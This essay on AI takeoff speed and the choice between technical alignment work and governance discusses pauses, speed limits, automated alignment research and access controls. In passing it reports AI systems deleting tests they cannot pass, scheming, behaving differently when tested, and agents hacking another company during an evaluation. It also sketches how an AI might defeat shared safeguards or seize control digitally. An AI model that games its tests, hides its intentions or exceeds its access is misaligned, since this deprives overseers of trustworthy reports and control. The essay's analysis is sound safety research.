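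A fix can also fail because the system has become more intelligent. Parents can persuade a small child that Santa Claus exists, but the same methods don't work on a teenager. Yudkowsky thinks many alignment problems won't appear in systems weak enough to be harmless, and that some will come back after a first patch has suppressed them. Researchers can try to produce these problems in the laboratory before they arise, but they have to guess correctly which ones are coming, recreate them realistically, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

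Yudkowsky and Shlegeris argued about this in the comments under *The Problem*. Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its owners can learn a lot while it is small, but they will find out whether those lessons apply to an adult dragon only once it is big enough to burn the city down. He thought it made no difference whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow, or whether there was one dragon or a hundred.

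Shlegeris agreed that people can't test an AI in the exact situation that worries them, but he didn't think this meant their methods would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tried it there, because nothing that affects how it runs is different. He wanted to know what would change when an AI became able to take over, and why that change would make the methods fail.

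Shlegeris distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If AIs reach the plotting level much later, people will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. If they reach it much earlier, researchers can learn from AIs that plot badly, as with Kulveit's tripwires. The worst case is when AIs reach both levels at about the same time, which is more likely in a fast takeoff because they then cross even a wide gap in ability quickly. He therefore thinks speed matters a great deal to whether fixes carry over.

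Yudkowsky answered with invented numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could kill everyone. Researchers notice early signs of twelve of the changes and correctly imagine and test for another six, which leaves six that nobody saw coming. If a third of the researchers' solutions fail under those six changes, he wrote, everyone is dead.

Another commenter objected that this treats every solution as essential. Suppose each of three safeguards has a two-thirds chance of surviving the change. If all three have to work, people are safe about 30% of the time. If one is enough, because a single alarm leads the developers to shut the AI down, people are safe about 96% of the time. But the 96% holds only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, and an AI trying to get past them will look for a weakness they share.

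An AI differs from a car in a crash test because it may be looking for weaknesses. One participant compared it to a satellite that runs different software in test mode and launch mode, where engineers can test it only in test mode but must launch it in launch mode. An AI that can tell a real opportunity from a staged one poses much the same problem. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggested that people might get a warning if an AI with a 10% chance of taking over tried anyway because it expected stronger AIs to come along later. The commenter thought that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation.

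Yudkowsky also pointed out that existing methods were already failing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for example, was deleting software tests it couldn't pass. Shlegeris replied that people had predicted this sort of cheating for years. He thought that if researchers found techniques that stopped it, and those techniques kept working as models grew until AI could replace AI researchers, the techniques would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. He added that companies would probably be far more reckless than this scenario assumes.

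That last concession matters for the choice between technical and governance work. Shlegeris was defending a claim about what careful researchers could do in a gradual takeoff, while Yudkowsky was more interested in what companies would do. If Shlegeris is right on both points, the methods can carry over, but companies may not take enough care to ensure that they do. Spare safeguards cost money, and a company in a race has a reason to drop any that seem redundant. On this reading, a longer takeoff makes a rule requiring several independent safeguards more valuable, because there are methods worth requiring.

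If Yudkowsky is right that the methods would fail even when used carefully, a rule requiring them would only make people feel safer. But his argument supports the claim that they might fail more strongly than the claim that they must. A critic of the book, commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, accepted that building superintelligence might carry an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but objected that the book tries to prove that no current plan can work at all, which is much harder to show.

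### Letting AI do the research

Gradual progress makes technical work more productive, partly because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic proposed an approach called Bumpers, in case very capable AI arrives soon. Under this approach, developers look for signs of misalignment in a system, try to correct the cause, and repeat until the system is well aligned, as best they can tell. They keep monitoring it after release and resume correcting it if substantial warning signs appear. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

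None of this is possible until there is a realistic system to work on. So gradual progress may be a better argument for having skilled technical researchers during takeoff than for doing any particular piece of research now. Someone who trains today could be far more useful in a few years, when the systems are closer to the dangerous ones. Starting Bumpers-style work early also helps governance, because a company's written record of repeated failures and the reasons for them gives a regulator much better grounds for stepping in than a theoretical argument does.

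AI close to human ability could also do alignment research. In the discussion under *The Problem*, one participant imagined a company whose AIs are better at research than top human experts and aligned well enough to try hard even when nobody can check their work. Together they do about three million years of work per year, each thinks fifty times as fast as a person, and a fifth of them work on alignment. In two months, the AIs working on alignment would do as much as 10,000 top researchers could do in about eight years.

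A thousand human researchers would need eighty years to do that much. If the estimate is even roughly right, everything people do on alignment before then is a small share of the total, and the case for doing it now looks weak. The estimate also undermines much of the argument about calendar time, because an AI could work through a long chain of reasoning fifty times as fast as a person, though it couldn't speed up a training run or an experiment on human volunteers in the same way.

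Those AIs would already have to be aligned, so another participant objected that the argument assumes what it is supposed to show. The first participant replied that the problem was at least smaller, since people would only have to align systems around human level and could leave aligning superintelligence to those systems. This participant saw perhaps a 40% chance that such systems would scheme by default, meaning secretly work against their developers, and thought that modest extra effort along the way could help a lot.

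If that is right, early research is valuable even though it is a small share of the total, because the rest depends on it. A thousand people who make the first AIs that do research trustworthy would do more good than a thousand who spend the same years on problems those AIs will solve quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers more generally which preparations can wait. It recommends starting early on the design of institutions for new areas of governance, so some governance work shouldn't wait either.

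AI can already do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes automated researchers built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They take one known fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks, and look for a way to train it out of a model while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The automated researchers' best methods could outperform ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, who had to get their ideas right on the first try, while the AI could keep improving its scores.

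People already understood these faults, and benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix had worked. The most important question about a future system, whether it would turn on people if it could, has no such benchmark, so researchers have to measure something else that they hope correlates with the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that handing this work to AI could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the work is trying to deceive anyone. People would find the AIs' mistakes harder to spot than their own. Copies of one model share training and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a thousand of them checking one another's work may not catch much more than one would.

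The errors could also build up. If each generation of AI does the research used to judge whether the next is safe, a mistake about one generation affects the judgement of every later one. With a 90% chance of getting each judgement right, people would get five in a row right only about 59% of the time. Developing ways to check AI-written research is therefore one of the more valuable things people can work on now. The length of takeoff also becomes important again, because it determines how long people have to check one generation before the next arrives.

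Faster progress doesn't obviously favour safety here either. One sceptic in the discussion saw no reason to expect AI to help alignment research more than capability research, and thought capability research would stay ahead at any pace. The hopeful estimate depends on a company giving a fifth of its AI labour to alignment, but a company with a rival three months behind might give much less.

A government could require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their resources on alignment research, much as it requires banks to hold a minimum amount of capital. It could pass that rule before takeoff without knowing what the research would find, so some useful rules don't have to wait for a technical method. But inspectors would have to distinguish alignment research from work that only improves a product, and even the people doing the work often disagree about which is which.

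## The case that fast progress calls for governance that slows it

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to push for a slower takeoff assumes that people can influence its speed, and companies and governments can. A company decides how much computing power to use for training, how soon to use a new model to help build the next one, and when to stop and check what it has built. A government can restrict all of these choices. If AI is improving too fast for safety research to keep up, people can speed up the research or slow AI development.

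Suppose alignment research needs four more years and dangerous AI is three years away. Either a discovery that saves a year of research or a law that delays the AI by a year would close the gap. Unlike the discovery, the delay would also give more time to people working on other alignment problems, securing power grids or stockpiling vaccines, so it could be worth more than any single technical result. But the delay would probably be harder to get than the discovery. On average, a campaign with a one-in-ten chance of winning a year's delay is worth about as much as a research project that is certain to save five weeks.

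A law passed before a fast takeoff might stretch it from six months to two years. On this view, the people who most fear fast progress have the most reason to work on governance, although the usual rule is that a fast takeoff favours technical work.

### From solving the problem to buying time

MIRI had long expected fast progress and had worked on alignment research for many years. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over that research. Its leaders thought alignment research had moved too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they set out to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI continued some technical research, but its leaders had less hope that it would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time.

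Christiano, who argued for a more gradual takeoff in an earlier debate with Yudkowsky, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if nobody slows down. (His one-in-three estimate in the earlier debate was for a fast takeoff, whenever it came.) He put the risk of AI taking over within the year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that significantly slow them down.

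He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress, the search for better ways to build and train AI, until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. He thinks that with today's security, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The company that built it could then see its own models going wrong and still be unable to slow down, because China would keep going.

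Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that earlier calls for a pause made little sense to him because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

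Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, when they were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

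In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of buying time, but didn't say when anyone should use it.

### Rules to prepare in advance

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all AI research. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers would have to follow many of the rules they suggest. In their model, the quality of AI software, $A$, grows with the amount of research labour, $E$:

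$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, better software supplies more research labour, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller.

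Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what used to be a year of progress takes about five weeks. These figures are shaky because the plausible range in two of the three areas includes values at which progress would slow down, and because the calculation ignores any shortage of computing power or data. If they are roughly right, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after progress had already become ten times as fast.

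Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. Governments would first need to find out what is happening inside AI companies, which use new models before anyone else can. Companies would report AI's share of their research, which Sarma and colleagues also suggest disclosing. They would also report how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and any incidents involving internal systems. Independent auditors might test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, much as US nuclear inspectors work at power plants.

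Governments could also constrain automated research directly. They could allow it only where companies monitor it well enough, or cap how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research workloads in an emergency, and require companies to run some automated researchers on networks with no outside connection. An agreement to slow down could not work until someone had developed tools to check that nobody was cheating.

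Some preparations would help even if nobody managed to slow AI progress. Chan and colleagues suggest funding medical countermeasures early, because vaccines take longer to deliver than software patches. They also suggest writing emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, and helping officials use AI safely so that governments can respond faster.

### Amodei's speed limit

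Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee.
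4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without any human involvement or understanding.
5. Government and industry pace the frontier of AI development as a whole.

The government could also block a company from training a model, releasing it or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, and he would let states pass stricter laws in most areas.

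The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He suggests this instead of a ban on AI helping to build AI, which would be hard to define because AI companies have used AI for years to do routine jobs such as writing code that filters data.

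A waiting period matters most when progress is fastest. If developers have to wait 90 days before using each model to help build its successor, a chain of self-improving models can go through at most about four generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 14-day wait would allow about 26.

Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a fourteen-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier, and it may lengthen the wait. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than a hundred others.

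Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary.

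### How much time the limits would buy

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. If Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI from taking control, the waits would add only 84 days, even if nothing improved during them. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be proposing about 50 km/h but now thinks 85 is closer, and he wants the driver to stop.

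By the same arithmetic, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hopes for. But people and older models continue doing research during a waiting period.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates the effect of a mandatory 60 to 90 day wait. In the group's model, the wait delays the point when AI can fully automate AI research by about two months, and the point when it can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only "significantly" more capable models, a company might get round it by making many small improvements.

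The group expects a 14-day wait throughout takeoff to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. It estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though it suspects that figure is slightly low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns when training begins. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If both are right, a training delay substantially weakens the company's position in the race while barely delaying dangerous capabilities. The better justification for it is the security and alignment work that Anthropic does before January.

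Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Amodei has more confidence in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. They also disagree about how much delay is necessary. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and wants many years of slowdown.

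### Rivals and theft

If the leading companies slow down alone, others can catch up. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that companies reduce risk by spending more on monitoring and by delaying when something looks dangerous, and that only a company with a lead can do either. A pause now would use up that lead, and the leaders would have to take bigger risks later, with rivals close behind. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he would rather save the lead for later.

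Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause with a smaller downside. One company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would invite others to follow and resume if they didn't. A two-month pause would lose the company at most about two months of its lead. Irving admits that companies would have to use ambiguous evidence to judge whether their rivals were responding, and that companies aren't used to acting on such evidence.

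Scott Alexander opposes asking companies and their employees to stop regardless of what anyone else does. In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he says his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. The dispute is mostly about what to do if both fail. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin describes Alexander's fallback as letting the more careful companies accelerate so that they can spend their lead on safety before releasing anything. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

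Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He would hold talks with China while controlling exports to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. But if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, no lead is long enough and an international agreement is necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

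Model theft could make even a short pause too risky. A country nine months ahead can delay for up to nine months without falling behind, but it has no lead if a rival can copy its best model. Security therefore comes first in Christiano's plan. Every proposal for a pause by one company or country depends on security, which is technical work but doesn't make any model better aligned.

Amodei hopes voluntary limits will spread without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few candidates mention it. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The day before his second essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed the advance in its Gemini model to self-improvement.

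### Who decides, and when

When a chief executive asks Congress to regulate his industry, people will suspect that the rules would suit his own company, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Delay also harms people who have no say in a company's decisions. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

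Amodei says that society must help decide how people use AI, and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested decisions about which models to block, because the science of assessing their risks is too immature. He would still rather have the government make those decisions than trust companies to judge their own products. A fixed waiting period, such as 90 days, needs less judgement, but somebody still has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it.

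Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about regulating badly. In her view, overregulation would do little harm compared with letting dangerous AI through, and rules that go wrong would mostly just slow things down by accident. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to take an extremely long time to restart it. This is a good answer to Barnett's fear that regulation will overshoot, if overshooting means delay, but not to the worry that a government will slow everyone except a favoured company, which could then end up with far too much power.

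A pause could also come too early. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one speaker objected that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." People may tolerate a long pause only after they have seen what powerful AI can do, and a short, early one might make them less willing to accept another.

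Suppose the public would support a six-month pause today or a twelve-month pause a year from now. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives before the later pause can start. Waiting would then give a longer pause on average, eight months instead of six, but no pause at all if superintelligence comes within the year, which is when people would need one most. Erdil, who gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, has more reason to wait than Kokotajlo, who puts it above 50%.

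### What researchers have to do with the time

Outsiders can try to steal a company's models to test whether it has met Christiano's first condition for ending a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a pause that also lasts until alignment is ready, and nobody has a comparable test of whether it is. Without one, a pause is likely to end when people lose patience. Finding a convincing test is therefore among the most useful things technical researchers could do during a delay, along with building tools to verify that others have slowed down too.

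The alignment problem is far from solved. Christiano expects that better ways of grading AI's work and stopping models from gaming their grades will help for the next few generations. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI will find the answer during the intelligence explosion. Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that people don't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and aren't clearly on track to have one.

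Amodei's waiting period would help a little with this. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new model to improve capabilities, but their alignment researchers could use it immediately. Those researchers would have their company's best model without competition from capability research, provided that evaluators could tell the two kinds of research apart.

The value of a delay depends on how close researchers are to finishing alignment research. If that research could take anything up to twenty years, as assumed earlier, a two-month delay raises the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point, and a ten-year delay raises it by up to fifty. If researchers are confident of finishing within a few months of the deadline, a two-month delay could provide most of the benefit of a longer one. Companies can also make a delay more useful by assigning more people to safety work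 while it lasts, as Anthropic is doing and as Irving's version of a pause requires.

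## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

Amodei's waiting period and Lifland's limits on computing power would both slow the growth of AI capability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects depend much more on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, even if the models improve much faster. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

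*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention (better AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people deciding to use the products). In Narayanan's slides on the paper, the invention is the language model and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. People adapt more deeply only later, for example by using extremely personalised software. A software company could put a better model into its editor within days, but a bank that wanted every employee to make their own software would have to rethink its security checks, its contracts and who is responsible when something breaks.

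Adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

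Learning can be slow too. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how quickly developers could put more cars on harder roads. The AI Futures Project disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay. It thinks the real obstacle is that AI needs far more data than people do, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that this could change. But even if cars learned faster, regulators would still need records from millions of miles of driving to show that they were safe, because fatal crashes are rare.

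The AI Futures Project also thinks hospitals' official purchases are a poor measure of how much doctors use AI. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people who use AI don't use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hours don't always reflect influence, though, since a government official could get a disastrous tariff policy from a single chatbot conversation.

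The economy still looked fairly normal in 2026. Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, accepted that unemployment below 5% and average growth fitted their account. But these figures don't rule out a fast takeoff. In the earlier example where AI output triples every year, annual growth is still only about 2% four years before the economy doubles in a single year.

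### Protecting the places where people use AI

If the danger depends mainly on where and how people use a model, making the model safer can prevent only some of the harm. A model can't distinguish a charity's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can check where the links lead, and a bank can delay a large payment to a new account. Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse misuse will always be brittle, so the main defences have to be elsewhere. They would therefore prioritise societal resilience and rules for particular uses over alignment.

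*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defines resilience as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm". When worms began spreading across the internet, for example, companies improved their software, installed patches faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments didn't have to restrict access to computers. Similarly, someone who learns from AI how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop that person whether the instructions came from AI or a textbook.

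They criticise the alternative, nonproliferation, which means preventing most people from getting dangerous models. Nuclear nonproliferation was costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict openly published models, then perhaps paid access to private ones, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the effect of these restrictions.

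In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggests that people build defences in the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer".

Slow adoption makes this harder. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, but a hospital defending itself often does. Suppose criminals get a new hacking ability six months after the leading companies do, and hospitals install a defence eighteen months after the leading companies get the ability. The hospitals are then vulnerable for a year. If capability grows faster, another kind of attack may arrive before they have dealt with the last one. So the speed of AI progress matters a great deal to resilience, even if it matters less to jobs and economic growth.

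This also affects where an extra person would help most. Money for resilience may be getting easier to find. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation calls alignment "only one part of the puzzle" and says AI resilience is also necessary. But a foundation can't directly protect every school, hospital and power company. Kapoor and Narayanan see the US government's difficulty in making and carrying out ordinary policy as the obstacle. Someone who helped a public agency distribute software fixes quickly might therefore do more good than someone who developed another fix.

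### What the authors concede, and what they don't

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts, and they expected automation of AI research to increase gradually. They revised their position in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research.

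The new essay is only a partial reversal. *AI as Normal Technology* never depended on AI being weak, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that people who came to accept the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. A much better model would refute the thesis only if it also changed the world quickly.

Kapoor and colleagues still deny that superintelligence would remove the obstacles to change. AI might find promising drugs very quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. But they also want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently.

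Some people who argue that adoption sets the pace also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow it, which complicates the reassurance that slow adoption seems to offer. Patients would benefit from faster drug trials, but a general campaign against delay could also remove checks on dangerous uses. Someone has to decide which delays to keep, and that is difficult governance work even if every model is aligned.

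They also deny that AI can yet do open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on messier ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the test with better models, so this part of their position could change quickly.

### AI companies as their own customers

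The most serious objection is that the companies that build AI can adopt it quickly themselves. The AI Futures Project expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company doesn't have to persuade hospitals or retrain a nation's workers before it uses a new model to improve the next one. Its staff are unusually good at using AI and face few regulations on doing so.

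This is already happening to some extent. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two.

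Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment doesn't answer this objection, because using a model for research inside the company is also deployment. Their prediction that automation will increase gradually doesn't answer it either. The AI Futures Project agrees there may be no sudden jump, but points out that a smooth curve can still become extremely steep.

A better reply is that a very capable AI inside a company would still need knowledge and control of the outside world to cause a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories would be harder than speeding up AI research, but expects superintelligence to help with those obstacles too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

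### Which steps would be slow

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, lists six conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe. Two of them are that a superintelligent AI exists and that it could cause a catastrophe if it had enough knowledge and control. The other four determine how quickly the catastrophe follows.

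| Condition | Slow or blocked if | Fast if |
|---|---|---|
| The AI already knows enough | Developers have kept crucial knowledge out of its reach | The knowledge is in its training data or freely available |
| If not, it can find out | It needs physical experiments | It can test its ideas on a computer |
| It gets control of something dangerous | Several people must approve, or someone must turn a physical key | One stolen password is enough |
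| It misuses that control | It is aligned, or has a reason to wait | It is misaligned and acts at once |

An AI that already knows enough can skip the second row. It might only have to get past the security around an existing dangerous system, whereas an AI that had to invent a new weapon would have to wait for experiments. Mathematical proofs don't need a laboratory, but Luuk notes that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds it into a working system.

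Digital routes can be fast at every step. An AI might try thousands of ways into a network, steal a password, then move money or reconfigure a company's cloud computers before anyone noticed. Much AI research also happens on computers, so the need for physical experiments may do little to slow the feedback loop that worries the AI Futures Project. Training runs still take time and need chips, but these limits differ from those in a drug trial.

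Luuk simulated agents of different intelligence searching for useful ideas. Intelligence, $\beta$, is the chance that an agent picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random, and $r$ is the share of available ideas that would work. An agent with intelligence $\beta_1$ finds its next useful idea $M$ times as quickly as a less intelligent one with $\beta_2$:

$$M = \frac{r + \beta_1(1-r)}{r + \beta_2(1-r)}$$

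With $\beta$ at 0.9 for the superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one, the superintelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast if one idea in ten would work. Its advantage approaches a limit of ninefold as good ideas become rarer. That limit is just 0.9 divided by 0.1, and Luuk chose both numbers, so it is less informative than it sounds. A real superintelligence might also design quicker tests, which the simulated one can't do.

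Testing time made a much bigger difference. Even an agent that always picked the best idea took 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Again, this mostly follows from Luuk's assumption, here that each physical test takes a hundred times as long. The simulation shows what would follow if experiments were slow, but their actual speed depends on what an AI needs to find out.

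Requiring permission for important steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in the digital scenario. To see why, suppose a person needs eighty days to find a way into a system and an AI needs eight. If both must wait another ten days for approval, the person takes ninety days and the AI eighteen, so a tenfold advantage becomes fivefold. But the AI still gets in after eighteen days unless someone notices what it is doing during the wait and refuses approval.

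Luuk calls a catastrophe "fast" if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, and "slow" if it takes months to years. A four-month catastrophe would therefore count as slow, even though it would fit within what most people in this debate call a fast takeoff. People would have to put the approval rules in place before even a "slow" catastrophe like this one began.

Luuk recommends auditing what AI systems can do to important infrastructure, requiring separate people to approve dangerous actions, and having AI advise rather than act by default. To meet the AI Futures Project's objection, these rules would have to cover an AI company's own research as well as its products. Luuk expects commercial pressure against such controls. This pressure would be especially strong in a company whose AI could run experiments all night if nobody had to approve them.

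Luuk thinks limits on intelligence are less useful. In a fast takeoff, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough, and in a slow one, people would also have time to control what the system can do. But Amodei's waiting period would apply before a company used its new model to build another, so governments could set it up in advance, as they could with Luuk's approval rules.

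Controls also work only if an AI can't get around them. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical powers, and a superintelligence will always find it, then controls are futile and only alignment is left. He doesn't think this follows from superintelligence alone, because the AI would also need enough information and access to exploit the flaw before anyone responded. Security researchers can test this on particular systems by giving the strongest available AI a limited account and seeing whether it can gain more access.

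## Is capability still rising gradually?

Learning from each generation of AI in time to make the next one safe requires progress to be gradual in two ways. No model can be vastly more capable than the one before it, and new models can't arrive too quickly for people to respond. The evidence from 2026 is fairly reassuring about the size of the jumps between models, but much less so about how quickly new models arrive.

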